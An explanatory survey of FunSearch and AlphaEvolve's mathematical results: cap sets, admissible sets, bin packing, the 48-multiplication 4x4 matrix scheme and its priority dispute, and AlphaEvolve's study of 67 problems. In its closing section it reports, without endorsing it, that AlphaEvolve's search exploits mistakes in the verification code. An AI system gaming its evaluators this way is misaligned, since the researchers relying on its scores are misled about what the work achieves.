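In dimension 8, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points, 16 more than the previous record. In dimensions 1 to 7, it matched the best known sizes, which are listed in Romera-Paredes's 2024 conference keynote.

Only four of 140 runs found a cap set of size 512, according to the supplement. Romera-Paredes and colleagues say their results took on the order of a million model samples. This is probably the figure for one run, because a single successful search in the supplement took about two million. If so, the 140 runs together needed far more.

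Cheaper attempts since then have fallen well short of FunSearch's result. Ellenberg and colleagues made eight runs with each of seven language models, costing roughly $0.50 to $20 per run. Their largest cap set had 448 points, the same size as the product of the 112-point set in dimension 6 and the four-point set in dimension 2. One run with fifty times the budget ended at 370 points. They recommend many short searches over a few long ones.

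Reading the program helped the researchers understand the new cap set. They noticed that the first 128 vectors it added contained no zeros, the next 256 had four non-zero entries each, and the last 128 had five. A cap set is unordered, so this pattern was visible only because the priority function had sorted the vectors.

The cap set contains exactly half of the 256 vectors of length 8 without zeros. To find out which half, the researchers went back to the code. The priority depended heavily on three comparisons: whether the second entry equals the eighth, the third equals the seventh, and the fourth equals the sixth. The cap set contains exactly those zero-free vectors for which at least two of these equalities hold. With similar rules for the other vectors, the researchers wrote out an explicit construction made of four groups of 128 vectors. It resembles the known construction of the 112-point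 cap set in dimension 6.

The new cap set did not improve the lower bound on the growth constant. The eighth root of 512 is 2^(9/8), or about 2.181, which is below both the 2.1955 from the 112-point set and Tyrrell's record of 2.2180. A cap set in dimension 8 would need at least 586 points to beat that record directly.

### Admissible sets

To improve the growth constant, Romera-Paredes and colleagues used FunSearch to look for better lists of code words for Edel and Tyrrell's construction. The construction combines three six-dimensional cap sets, A₀ with 12 points and A₁ and A₂ with 112 points each. For example, the word 1202 stands for the product A₁ × A₂ × A₀ × A₂ in dimension 24, and the full construction is the union of the products for all the words.

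The three ingredients are compatible in two ways. Two points of A₀ and one point of A₁ or A₂ never sum to zero. Nor do three points taken one from each set. A list of words is an admissible set if it also meets two conditions:

- For any two words, each has a 0 in some position where the other does not.
- For any three words, there is a position where their symbols are 0, 1, 2 or 0, 0, 1 or 0, 0, 2, in some order.

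Tyrrell proves that the union is then a cap set. Suppose three distinct points in the union sum to zero. They cannot all come from the same word, because a product of cap sets is a cap set. If two come from one word and the third from another, the first condition gives a position where the first word has a 0 and the other does not. In that block, the points have two components in A₀ and one in A₁ or A₂, which cannot sum to zero. If the points come from three different words, the second condition gives a block where the sum cannot be zero either.

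FunSearch looked for lists in which every word has the same number of non-zero symbols and no two words have their non-zero symbols in the same set of positions. For words of length 12 with 7 non-zero symbols, such a list can have at most 792 words, the number of ways to choose 7 of the 12 positions. The skeleton is again greedy, and the priority function now ranks words.

Three of five runs found all 792 words, which raised the lower bound on the growth constant from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The supplement compares this result with that of a SAT solver, the kind of program Tyrrell had used. The researchers ran 1,024 copies in parallel for at least 50 hours each, and none found a full list of this size, even with the extra constraints Tyrrell had worked out by hand.

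### A symmetry read from code

The researchers then studied the function that had produced the 792 words. To make it easier to read, they had FunSearch evolve it further with a slightly different score. They subtracted one millionth of a point for every word outside the list that the function ranked above a word in it. This favoured functions that described the list closely and relied less on the skeleton to reject bad words. The new function was longer, but its regularities were easier to see.

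The function loops through a word's twelve positions, numbered 0 to 11. At each position i, it compares the symbol there only with the symbols four and eight places earlier, wrapping around at the start of the word. Apart from these comparisons, it uses only the remainder when i is divided by 4. It therefore treats the positions as four separate groups: {0, 4, 8}, {1, 5, 9}, {2, 6, 10} and {3, 7, 11}. Rotating the three symbols within any group leaves the word's priority unchanged.

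The skeleton might still have accepted a word and rejected its rotation, so the researchers checked whether the list had the same symmetry, and it did. The full lists from the other two successful runs were also symmetric, although fewer than 1% of all full lists of this size are. Romera-Paredes and colleagues suggest that symmetric lists need shorter programs, and that a model trained on code written by people tends to produce short programs.

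They next wrote a skeleton that builds only symmetric lists. It divides each word into groups of three symbols and chooses one of seven patterns for each group: 000, 001, 002, 012, 021, 111 or 222. Each pattern stands for all its rotations, so 001 also includes 010 and 100. The other patterns are useless because their own rotations break the rules. For example, the rotations of 112 have no 0 in any position.

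The new search space is far smaller. For words of length 24 with 17 non-zero symbols, there are about 45 billion possible words, too many to rank one by one. With eight groups and seven patterns there are at most 7⁸ combinations, or about 5.8 million. FunSearch could now handle much longer words:

| Length of words | Non-zero symbols | Words found | Largest possible list | Bound on growth constant |
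|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7 | 792 | 792 | 2.2184 |
| 15 | 10 | 3,003 | 3,003 | 2.2195 |
| 21 | 15 | 43,596 | 54,264 | 2.2200 |
| 24 | 17 | 237,984 | 346,104 | 2.2202 |

Progress slowed quickly in the best run at length 15, according to figures Davis obtained. The starting function gave a list 1,161 words short of the full 3,003. The list was 468 short after 840 calls to the model and 75 short after 88,548. Completing it took 1,732,100 calls.

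### From 237,984 words to 2.2202

Each 0 in a word divides the size of the product by 112/12, or about 9.3, because it puts a 12-point set where there could be a 112-point one. Every word in the longest list has seven 0s, which together divide the size by about 6.2 million. A union of 237,984 such products would therefore be smaller than a single plain product of 112-point sets.

Edel solved this by applying the construction twice, the first time to build better starting sets. The first round can use the four words 0222, 1022, 1102 and 1110. The union of the corresponding products is a cap set in dimension 24 with 4 × 12 × 112³ points, and it replaces A₀. The product of four copies of A₁ replaces A₁, and the product of four copies of A₂ replaces A₂, with 112⁴ points each. Each 0 in a word now divides the size of the product by only 112/48, or about 2.33, and seven 0s divide it by about 377.

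Using the 237,984 words on these ingredients gives a cap set in dimension 24 × 24 = 576. It is larger than the plain product of 96 copies of the 112-point set by a factor of 237,984/377, or about 632. The growth constant is therefore at least

2.1955 × 632^(1/576) ≈ 2.2202.

The gain over Tyrrell's record is about 0.0022, more than three times his gain over Edel. It is still small compared with the distance to the upper bound of 2.7551. Tyrrell's limit of 2.2331 for these six-dimensional ingredients still applies.

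### Bin packing

FunSearch was also applied to a practical problem, online bin packing, in which items of different sizes arrive one at a time and each must go into a bin of fixed capacity before the next one appears. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. A common rule, best fit, puts each item into the fullest bin that still has room for it. For this problem, the skeleton puts each item into the bin with the highest score, and FunSearch evolved the scoring function, starting from best fit.

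On a test with 100,000 items, best fit used 3.79% more bins than a theoretical minimum, and the evolved rule used 0.03% more. Romera-Paredes and colleagues had evolved the rule on sets of only 5,000 items, so it also worked on larger sets than those used to develop it. The rule puts an item into a nearly full bin only if the fit is very tight. Otherwise it usually chooses a bin with more space, which avoids leaving gaps too small for any later item. The comparison somewhat favours FunSearch, because its rule was tuned to one distribution of item sizes, while best fit is a general-purpose rule.

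### What people supplied

Press coverage presented FunSearch as a language model that had outdone mathematicians, and critics objected that people had done much of the work. Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, but FunSearch probably isn't a milestone in scientific discovery*, pointed out that people had to write new code for each problem. Davis argued that the model showed remarkably little mathematical understanding, since nobody told it what the problem was or showed it the rest of the program. He wrote that even a model with superhuman mathematical ability would have had no opportunity to use it. He gave Ellenberg 99.99% of the credit for the symmetry.

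Davis slightly overstates how little information the model received, because the comment in the priority function mentions the cap set. Otherwise his description is accurate, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues agree with much of it. They believe the model makes little use of context about the problem and describe it as a source of varied programs "with occasionally interesting ideas".

FunSearch can in principle evolve a whole program, but its researchers found that results improved significantly when people supplied the known parts as a skeleton. The model then works on the part that matters and has fewer chances to make a mistake that would break the entire program. The researchers accept that a fixed skeleton may rule out some good programs. Omar Fawzi, a co-author, says that the choice of skeleton is crucial and that the skeleton guarantees a valid cap set.

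Romera-Paredes and colleagues write that the skeleton leaves FunSearch to evolve the priority function, "precisely the part that is usually the hardest to come up with". Davis disagrees, arguing that a good new skeleton is much harder to devise than a good priority function, and that this is why people had to write the skeleton.

Later experiments by Ellenberg and colleagues show how much results depend on the choice of skeleton. The task was to select as many points as possible from a square grid so that no three form an isosceles triangle. One skeleton added points in order of priority, while another started from the full grid and removed them. The two formulations are mathematically equivalent, but the functions that FunSearch evolved for removing points did worse on average than removing points at random. A small change to the skeleton, requiring the selected points to be symmetric, raised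 the best result on a 32-by-32 grid from 46 points to 52, compared with the best known result of 56.

The objection applies much more to the bound of 2.2202 than to the 512-point cap set. For the bound, people supplied the six-dimensional ingredients, the rules for combining them and the symmetric skeleton. FunSearch found the 792-word list that the SAT solver could not, with a symmetry that nobody had asked for, and later wrote the functions that ranked the longer words. For the 512-point set, the skeleton contained little more than the definition of a cap set. Mathematicians had built the previous record of 496 points by combining smaller cap sets, but FunSearch had no instructions for doing this when it went from 256 points to 512.

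## AlphaEvolve and the 48-multiplication scheme for 4-by-4 matrices

AlphaEvolve can rewrite whole files of code, whereas FunSearch could change only one short function inside a program that people had written. *AlphaEvolve* (May 2025), the Google DeepMind post that introduced the system, reports a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers (numbers of the form a + bi, where i² = −1) using 48 multiplications. Applying Strassen's scheme twice takes 49.

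### What changed from FunSearch

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, the white paper behind the announcement, list these differences:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | one function | a whole file |
| Length of evolved code | 10–20 lines | up to hundreds of lines |
| Programming language | Python | any |
| Testing one program | up to 20 minutes on one processor | hours, in parallel, on AI chips |
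| Samples from the model | millions | thousands |
| Language models | small, with no benefit from larger ones | the strongest available |
| Prompt | earlier programs | also background on the problem and test results |
| Scores | one | several |

These changes depend on one another. FunSearch needed millions of suggestions, so each test had to use little computing time. AlphaEvolve used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is fast, together with Gemini 2.0 Pro, which makes fewer but better suggestions. It needs only thousands of suggestions, so it can use around 100 hours of computing time to test each program. A million tests of that length would take 100 million hours. Long tests also make it practical to evolve programs that run lengthy searches.

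The user gives AlphaEvolve a working program and an evaluator, and marks the blocks of code that may change. Everything outside those blocks is the skeleton. The starting code can be crude as long as it runs. AlphaEvolve then follows the same loop as FunSearch, but each prompt contains one program to improve and several others as inspiration. The prompt also includes the programs' scores and any background the user has provided, such as equations or research papers.

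The model writes its edits as search-and-replace blocks. Each block quotes a passage from the current program exactly and gives the new text for it. For example, the model can quote the line `return optax.adam(learning_rate)` and replace it with one that calls `optax.adamw`. One reply can contain several blocks, so the model can add a setting in one place and use it in another. For very short programs, the user can have the model write out the whole code block instead.

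AlphaEvolve tests each new program on small or easy cases first, and only programs that do well go on to harder ones, so the system wastes little time on broken code. The evaluator can return several scores, and Novikov and colleagues found that this often helps even when only one score matters. Their explanation is that programs that do well on different measures tend to work in different ways, so the prompts contain more varied examples. A language model can also grade qualities that are hard to measure with code, such as simplicity.

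AlphaEvolve's program store uses separate islands, as FunSearch does, combined with a method that preserves many different kinds of good programs. Some of the instructions in the prompt also evolve. The model generates these instructions, and AlphaEvolve stores them separately.

### A program that searches for schemes

FunSearch's programs built cap sets directly. For matrix multiplication, the DeepMind researchers had AlphaEvolve improve a numerical search algorithm, which then looked for schemes.

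Suppose the algorithm is looking for a 4-by-4 scheme with 48 multiplications. Each multiplication corresponds to three lists of 16 numbers, which makes 48 × 3 × 16 = 2,304 numbers. The algorithm fills the lists with random values, adds up the 48 rank-one arrays, and compares the sum with the array that represents matrix multiplication. The total error, called the loss, is the sum of the squared differences over all 4,096 cells. The algorithm uses calculus to work out how a small change to each number would affect the loss, then changes them all slightly in the direction that reduces it. It repeats this many times. If the loss reaches exactly zero, the numbers form a correct scheme.

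People supplied this basic method. The starting program contained the loss, a rule for choosing the random values, and Adam, a standard method for deciding how far to move each number at each step. In DeepMind's published example, the starting program also used complex numbers.

A simple search of this kind often fails. It can get stuck where every small change makes the loss worse. It can also reduce the loss by making some numbers larger and larger so that they nearly cancel, without ever reaching zero. In the published example, AlphaEvolve made 15 successive edits, and many of them address these problems:

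- **Noise.** The new program adds small random amounts to the steps, to the 2,304 numbers and to the target array, which can shake the search loose. The noise in the numbers themselves fades to zero by the end of the run.
- **Limits on size.** The search starts from smaller random values. A variant of Adam called AdamW keeps shrinking the numbers, and the loss includes a penalty for large ones. The program also cuts back numbers above a threshold, which falls and rises again every 2,000 steps.
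- **Pressure towards simple values.** A new term in the loss measures how far the numbers are from whole numbers and halves. Its weight starts at zero and grows during the run, so the search first looks for an approximate solution and then tidies it.
- **More settings to vary.** The starting program tried different values for two settings, the size of the random starting numbers and the size of the steps. The final program varied 13.

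Novikov and colleagues call the changes "highly non-trivial". Most are familiar machine-learning techniques, so AlphaEvolve's contribution was mainly to choose, combine and tune them by trial and error.

The evolved code doesn't always work as its comments suggest. One passage replaces some of the numbers with random values, to encourage exploration according to its comment. But the program does this after adding up the rank-one arrays, so the replacements don't affect the main error, only the pressure towards simple values and the penalty for large ones. AlphaEvolve keeps changes that score well, even if the comments explaining them are wrong.

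### From decimals to an exact scheme

A numerical search normally ends with decimals such as 0.4998 and a loss close to zero, so the scheme it finds is only approximate. Rounding can make the scheme exact only if the numbers are already close to simple values. Often they are not, because a change of basis can turn a neat scheme into an equally correct one full of awkward decimals. The search is therefore pushed towards whole numbers and halves, and the researchers also asked for such solutions in the prompt.

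The evaluator rounds every number to the nearest whole number or half. For complex numbers, it rounds the two parts, a and b, separately. It then checks whether the rounded lists still give the right array. Each cell of a rank-one array is a product of three rounded numbers, so both of its parts are multiples of 1/8, and so are those of each cell in the sum. A cell is therefore either exactly right or wrong by at least 1/8, so an approximate solution cannot pass as an exact one.

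The evaluator runs each evolved program on a set of matrix sizes, several times per size, with different random starting values. For each size, the score combines the lowest number of multiplications found with the share of runs that found it. The share matters because the number of multiplications is a whole number, so a program can improve without lowering it. If one program reaches 49 multiplications in 1% of its runs and another does so in 5%, the second is a better starting point for further edits, although neither has set a record.

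### The results

AlphaEvolve matched the best known number of multiplications for 38 of the 54 matrix sizes the researchers tried, improved it for 14 and fell short for two. The table shows half of the improvements, with the exponent each new scheme gives when applied recursively.

| Matrices | Previous record | AlphaEvolve | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2×4 by 4×5 | 33 | 32 | 2.8185 |
| 3×4 by 4×6 | 56 | 54 | 2.7982 |
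| 3×4 by 4×7 | 66 | 63 | 2.8052 |
| 4×4 by 4×4 | 49 | 48 | 2.7925 |
| 4×4 by 4×5 | 62 | 61 | 2.8144 |
| 4×4 by 4×8 | 98 | 96 | 2.8221 |
| 4×5 by 5×6 | 93 | 90 | 2.8197 |

Some of the improvements depend on others. A 4-by-8 matrix consists of two 4-by-4 matrices side by side, so a 48-multiplication scheme for 4-by-4 matrices gives a 96-multiplication scheme for multiplying a 4-by-4 matrix by a 4-by-8 matrix. For some sizes, though not for the 4-by-4 case, the researchers also added their own ideas to the starting program.

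AlphaEvolve matched the records of 93 multiplications for 5-by-5 matrices and 23 for 3-by-3 matrices. According to *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026), 23 is the minimum for 3-by-3 matrices when the arithmetic is done modulo 2.

The exponent of the 4-by-4 scheme, log₄ 48, is only slightly below Strassen's 2.8074. For 1,024-by-1,024 matrices, five levels of recursion take 48⁵, or about 255 million, multiplications, almost 10% fewer than the 282 million in Strassen's algorithm.

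An older scheme by Smirnov gives a lower exponent than the 48-multiplication scheme, about 2.774, by multiplying a 3-by-3 matrix by a 3-by-6 one using 40 multiplications. The 4-by-4 result stood out because DeepMind believed nobody had previously improved on Strassen's algorithm in such a simple case.

### Was it the first improvement in 56 years?

Novikov and colleagues call the scheme "the first improvement, after 56 years, over Strassen's algorithm in this setting". Whether this is true depends on how "this setting" is defined.

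Critics pointed to Winograd's 48-multiplication method of 1968, which predates Strassen's scheme. It can multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers but cannot be applied recursively. In 1970, Abraham Waksman reduced the count to 46 for arithmetic that allows division by 2, and Andreas Rosowski later removed that condition. Their methods cannot be applied recursively either. The white paper excludes all such methods in a footnote, but the headline claim does not mention this restriction.

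The white paper limits its more precise claim to arithmetic of characteristic 0, such as that of ordinary and complex numbers, where adding 1 to itself never gives 0, however many times it is done. This limit is meant to exclude AlphaTensor's 47-multiplication scheme, which works modulo 2.

Even the precise claim, that AlphaEvolve found the first 48-multiplication scheme over the complex numbers that can be applied recursively, turned out to be wrong. In *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication*, Moran, Schwartz and Yuan (2026) analyse another such scheme, which Igor Kaporin published in 2024. Kaporin used nonlinear least squares, a conventional numerical method for solving equations approximately. His scheme solves the same 4,096 equations as AlphaEvolve's, one for each cell of the array, so it can also be applied recursively. Epoch AI still credits AlphaEvolve with the first such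 scheme.

| Method | Year | Multiplications | Works recursively | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd | 1968 | 48 | no | any in which entries commute |
| Strassen, applied twice | 1969 | 49 | yes | any |
| Waksman | 1970 | 46 | no | commuting entries, division by 2 |
| AlphaTensor | 2022 | 47 | yes | modulo 2 |
| Kaporin | 2024 | 48 | yes | complex numbers |
| AlphaEvolve | 2025 | 48 | yes | complex numbers |

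Kaporin's result weakens the case that this problem needed a language model, because he also searched numerically over the complex numbers and reached 48 multiplications with a conventional method. But AlphaEvolve found a different scheme. Moran and colleagues prove that no change of basis can turn Kaporin's scheme into one that uses only real numbers, whereas AlphaEvolve's can be converted.

### Removing the complex numbers

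The difference matters because most matrices in practice contain real numbers. A scheme with complex coefficients still gives the right answer for them, but the intermediate values become complex numbers, and multiplying two of these takes at least three real multiplications. The 48-multiplication scheme saves only about 2% at each level of recursion. Offsetting a factor of three would take 54 levels, and therefore matrices with 4⁵⁴ rows.

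Dumas and colleagues found a version with only rational coefficients in June 2025, a month after DeepMind's announcement. They suspected that the complex numbers might result only from the choice of basis. For example, Strassen's scheme has integer coefficients, but a change of basis that multiplies one coordinate by i introduces complex ones.

Dumas and colleagues used the symmetry of AlphaEvolve's scheme to look for a suitable basis. They identified a group of 32 transformations that each rearrange the 48 products without changing the scheme. These transformations divide the products into families of 16 and 32, and one product from each family is enough to generate the rest. The researchers therefore only had to find a change of basis that made two such products rational, along with four transformations that generate the group. They found one, and the same approach worked for the 63-multiplication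 scheme in the table above.

The 4-by-4 scheme turned out to be highly symmetric, although nothing in the published score or loss rewarded symmetry. Novikov and colleagues had suggested that evolving a search algorithm works best for problems whose solutions are not symmetric.

Moran and colleagues later replaced this partly intuitive search with a general test. Each product in a scheme has three matrices of coefficients, O, P and Q. A change of basis uses three invertible matrices, X, Y and Z, and replaces them with

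XOY⁻¹, YPZ⁻¹ and ZQX⁻¹.

When one multiplies these together, Y and Z cancel, leaving XMX⁻¹, where M = OPQ. If the new scheme is real, XMX⁻¹ must stay the same when every i is replaced by −i. Writing a bar for that replacement, it follows that the matrix S = X̄⁻¹X satisfies

SM = M̄S and SS̄ = I,

where I is the identity matrix. The same S must work for all 48 products. A computer can look for it by solving linear equations, and if there is none, the scheme has no real equivalent. Kaporin's scheme fails this test. When a suitable S does exist, it can be used to work out X.

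Moran and colleagues also prove that no change of basis turns AlphaEvolve's scheme into one with only whole-number coefficients. This helps explain why AlphaTensor could not have found it, since its game allowed only whole numbers. AlphaEvolve's evaluator also accepted halves, which Kauers and Moosbauer's random walks could not use because they ran modulo 2, where dividing by 2 is impossible.

### Speed and accuracy

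The rational scheme works in any arithmetic that allows division by 2. The University of Lille catalogue now lists it as the standard entry for 4-by-4 matrices. Besides its 48 main multiplications, the scheme in its first form needed 315 additions, subtractions and multiplications by constants. Dumas, Pernet and colleagues (2026), in *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice*, reduced the 315 to 204. The best version of Strassen's scheme applied twice needs 156 of these operations.

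Saving one multiplication therefore adds 48 other operations. If both schemes are applied recursively down to single numbers, the newer one needs fewer total operations only for matrices with more than about 24 million rows. In practice, programs usually stop much earlier and multiply the remaining blocks in the ordinary way. With a single level of recursion, the newer scheme needs fewer operations once the blocks are 25-by-25 or larger, but it saves at most about 2%.

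AlphaEvolve also sped up matrix multiplication without using the new scheme. Google's software divides large matrices into tiles that fit in its chips' memory, and AlphaEvolve found a better rule for choosing the tile size. According to Novikov and colleagues, this made one important routine 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

Fast schemes also tend to be less accurate than the ordinary method, because they add and subtract large intermediate results that should cancel, and computers round each of those results slightly. In March 2026, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic reduced this error by searching equivalent forms of the 48-multiplication scheme for one that magnifies rounding errors as little as possible (*A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices*).

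Their error bound grows like n^2.335, compared with n^2.628 for the first rational version and n^2.772 for Strassen's scheme. These figures apply when the size of the input matrices is measured by the sum of their squared entries. If it is measured by the largest entry, Strassen's scheme still has a slightly better bound. In tests on random matrices, the new version was almost always the most accurate of the fast schemes. The extra accuracy makes it somewhat slower, because it needs 284 additions and other simple operations.

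### Is 47 possible?

Nobody has found a scheme with 47 multiplications outside characteristic 2, the kind of arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0. Epoch AI lists the problem as unsolved for the complex numbers, and the paper that reduced the additions to 204, last revised in October 2026, still gives 47 only for characteristic 2. Epoch AI thinks 48 is probably not the minimum, and warns that somebody might reach 47 with more computing power but no new mathematical insight.

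Small adjustments to the known schemes will probably not produce a shorter one. Li, Wang and Hu found an infinite family of 48-multiplication schemes, no two of which are related by a change of basis. Agarwal (2026), in *Certified local rank and uniqueness barriers for a 48-term matrix-multiplication decomposition*, shows that no two products in any of these schemes share a factor, so the flips used in random walks are impossible. Agarwal also proves that, for one scheme in the family, any shorter scheme must differ from it in at least 13 of its 48 products. Replacing 12 products can produce a different scheme, but it will still have 48.

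Agarwal proves a similar result for Strassen's scheme applied twice, which uses 49 multiplications. Reducing the number to 48 requires replacing at least nine of the 49 products. These results do not rule out a scheme with 47 multiplications that has little in common with the known ones.

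## AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems: gains, failures and exploited evaluators

*Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (2025) tests how widely AlphaEvolve's method works beyond matrix multiplication, using 67 problems, mostly from analysis, combinatorics and geometry. Bogdan Georgiev and Adam Zsolt Wagner of DeepMind wrote the paper with Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University and the Fields medallist Terence Tao. They reported every problem they tried, including the ones on which AlphaEvolve did badly.

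### The problems and the results

The researchers took both solved and unsolved problems from the literature. Most are about how large or small some quantity can be, such as the number of equal spheres that can touch a central one. As with cap sets, a construction can prove only one of the two bounds, upper or lower. The researchers mostly chose problems where a construction would be useful, so the results are weak evidence about how AlphaEvolve would do elsewhere in mathematics.

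Preparing a problem usually took up to a few hours. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the team started a new problem every day or two for a few months. AlphaEvolve improved the best known result on 23 of the 67 problems, equalled it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. Most of the improvements are small:

| Problem | Previous record | AlphaEvolve |
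|---|---|---|
| Most spheres touching a central one in 11 dimensions | 592 | 593 |
| Most points in a 64-by-64 grid with no isosceles triangle | 110 | 112 |
| Side of the smallest cube that holds 11 unit cubes | 2.9121 | 2.8945 |
| Upper bound on the constant in Erdős's minimum overlap problem | 0.380927 | 0.380924 |

Some of the 36 matches are problems with known answers, included as tests. In several of these, the best function is a bell curve, which the language model produced almost immediately. Other matches involve famous conjectures, for which AlphaEvolve found the standard examples but no counterexample, possibly because the conjectures are true.

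Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine that an expert could have found any one of the results in a few months. He and his colleagues took a day or two for each, often without being experts in the field. Expert knowledge still helped, for example on the problem of difference bases. The set {0, 1, 4, 6} has four elements, and every number from 1 to 6 is a difference between two of them. Its score is 4²/6, or about 2.667, and lower is better. The record was 2.6571, from a set of 128 numbers that covers every difference up to 6,166. AlphaEvolve could not beat this until the researchers gave it code for a classical construction, Singer difference sets, after which it reached 2.6390.

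### Search mode

Calling a language model costs far more than testing one arrangement of points. If each call produced a single arrangement, a conventional search could test vastly more of them for the same money. The researchers therefore usually used what they call search mode, in which AlphaEvolve evolves programs that search for constructions, as it did for matrix multiplication.

The evaluator gives each program the best construction found so far and a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve it. The program's score is that of the best construction it finds, and later programs can start from that construction. One call to the model can produce a program that tests millions of constructions. Programs that search broadly tend to do well at first, and programs that make fine adjustments do better later. A record often comes from a chain of different programs, which makes it hard to see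 how the search succeeded, but people can still study the construction itself.

Search mode set a new record on the isosceles-triangle problem, which Jordan Ellenberg and colleagues had also tried with FunSearch. In this problem, three evenly spaced points on a line count as a triangle. The best known sets had 28 points on a 16-by-16 grid and 56 on a 32-by-32 grid, which suggested that 112 would fit on a 64-by-64 grid. But Wagner, Ellenberg and two colleagues had found only 110, despite months of attempts with another AI system.

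The researchers told AlphaEvolve, based on the earlier sets, that the best sets are probably almost symmetric about two axes, that these axes may not cross exactly at the centre of the grid, and that most of the points probably lie near the grid's edge. After a few days AlphaEvolve found a set of 112 points. On a 100-by-100 grid it raised the record from 160 to 164, which the researchers doubt is the maximum.

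### Generalizer mode

In generalizer mode, a single program must produce a construction for any size n, and its score is an average over many sizes. The model receives the best constructions found so far, but only for small n. The researchers found that giving it less data made it more likely to find a general pattern.

They tried this on the last problem of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The task is to place rectangular tiles on an n-by-n grid, without overlaps, so that each row and each column has exactly one uncovered square. The aim is to use as few tiles as possible. A simple method uses 2n − 2 tiles, which is six for a 4-by-4 grid, but five are enough:

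| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | B | B |
| A | E | E | – |
| – | E | E | C |
| D | D | – | C |

Each letter marks one tile and each dash an uncovered square. When n is a perfect square, the minimum number of tiles is n + 2√n − 3. The competition's grid has n = 2025, so the minimum is 2,112, compared with 4,048 by the simple method.

The evaluator counted the tiles and added a penalty for every row or column with the wrong number of uncovered squares, so an almost correct tiling scored better than a very bad one. Overlapping tiles made the penalty infinite. AlphaEvolve found programs that produce optimal tilings for every perfect square, which leading language models could not do at the time. It cannot prove that the tilings are optimal, which is the harder part of the problem.

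The researchers asked in their prompt for a method that worked for every n, but they tested programs only on perfect squares. The resulting programs were optimal for those sizes but unreliable for others.

### Kakeya sets: from a pattern to a formal proof

Generalizer mode also produced new Kakeya sets. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction, and the aim is to make it as small as possible. Its points come from a grid like the one for cap sets, but with arithmetic modulo any prime p instead of modulo 3. In the 3-by-3 grid, the smallest Kakeya set has seven of the nine points. In three dimensions, about a quarter of the points are enough when p is large. The best known construction, by Boris Bukh and Ting-Wei Chao, had p³/4 + 7p²/8 points, plus an error of at most order p.

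One of AlphaEvolve's constructions works for every prime p that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Let g = (p − 1)/4. The main part of the set consists of all points (x, y, z) for which

y + x² + g + z and y + x² + g − z

are both squares modulo p. About half the numbers modulo p are squares, so about a quarter of the points qualify.

This part contains a line in every direction of the form (1, a, c). For any b and d, the points (t, at + b, ct + d), with t taking every value modulo p, form such a line. On this line the first expression equals t² + (a + c)t + b + d + g, which is the square of t + (a + c)/2 for every t if b + d + g = ((a + c)/2)². Similarly, the second expression is always a square if b − d + g = ((a − c)/2)². These two equations determine b and d, and the resulting line lies entirely in the set. The construction also includes points in the plane x = 0 to provide the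 remaining directions.

It is harder to count the points, because the parts overlap. The researchers gave AlphaEvolve's programs to Deep Think, a version of Gemini designed for long reasoning, and asked for a formula. For this construction, the size is

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8,

or 697 of the 2,197 points when p = 13. The researchers compared Deep Think's formulas with the actual sizes for several primes. In one case they then used AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes proofs in Lean, to turn Deep Think's argument into a formal proof.

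This last step worked only because the argument was long but elementary, and Lean's library contained everything the argument needed. In four dimensions, Deep Think's proof involved elliptic curves and gave only an approximate size. AlphaProof could not formalize it, and there was no exact formula to test, so the researchers checked the proof by hand. They did the same in five dimensions.

The mathematical gain was slight, because in each of these dimensions the two largest terms match those of Bukh and Chao, who had not tried to optimize the smaller ones. Tao recalls in *math discovery at scale* (2025), his blog post about the study, that the team at first thought the four-dimensional construction was a larger improvement, then found that Bukh and Chao had already published essentially the same one. He does not know whether the model had learned it from its training data.

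### Nikodym sets: an idea that people had to finish

In a Nikodym set, every point of the grid lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. Mathematicians expect even the smallest such set to fill almost the whole grid, so they try to delete as many points as possible. *New Nikodym Set Constructions over Finite Fields* (Tao, 2025) describes how AlphaEvolve's output led to a new result.

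In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve deleted eight curved surfaces, given by z = xⁱy for nonzero i from −4 to 4. Each has about p² points, so this removes about 8p². Deep Think then extended this idea to more surfaces. The points where a typical line meets a surface correspond to the roots of a polynomial, and a high-degree polynomial has no roots with probability about 1/e. If the surfaces behave independently, a line misses all k of them with probability about e⁻ᵏ. Roughly p² lines pass through each point, and only one of them has to miss every surface, so k can be about 2 ln p. This would delete about 2p² ln p points.

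Deep Think's output stated that the argument was only heuristic, because known theorems about such surfaces have error terms too large for a rigorous proof. The researchers then realized that deleting points at random gives the same number, with a much simpler proof. Tao writes in his blog post that this was an obvious thing to try in retrospect.

The heuristic argument also suggested an improvement, using only quadratic surfaces. A typical quadratic polynomial has no roots with probability ½, which is higher than 1/e, so lines should survive more often and more surfaces could be deleted. But Deep Think found a flaw. A quadratic rarely has exactly one root, so a line through a point on a deleted surface will usually meet that surface again, at another deleted point.

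Tao dealt with this by putting some random points back and repairing the few remaining failures individually. He also mixed quadratic surfaces with random deletion to avoid the large error terms. This gave a rigorous proof, written entirely by people, but for a weaker bound than the heuristic argument had predicted:

| Method in three dimensions | Points deleted, approximately | Status |
|---|---|---|
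| Random deletion | 2p² log p | proved |
| Quadratic surfaces and random deletion | 2.44p² log p | proved by Tao |
| Quadratic surfaces only | 2.89p² log p | conjecture |

AlphaEvolve's own construction is worse than random deletion for large p, because 8p² grows more slowly than p² log p. The construction was useful for suggesting the use of surfaces.

A small hint helped AlphaEvolve considerably in a related two-dimensional experiment. When q is the square of a prime, known Nikodym sets omit about q^1.5 of the q² points. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found sets that omitted only on the order of q log q points. After the researchers told it that q^1.5 was possible, without explaining how, it eventually found several constructions that achieved this.

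### How programs exploited the evaluators

Tao's blog post describes AlphaEvolve as "extremely good at locating 'exploits' in the verification code". The search keeps programs that score well, including those that do so because of a mistake in the evaluator.

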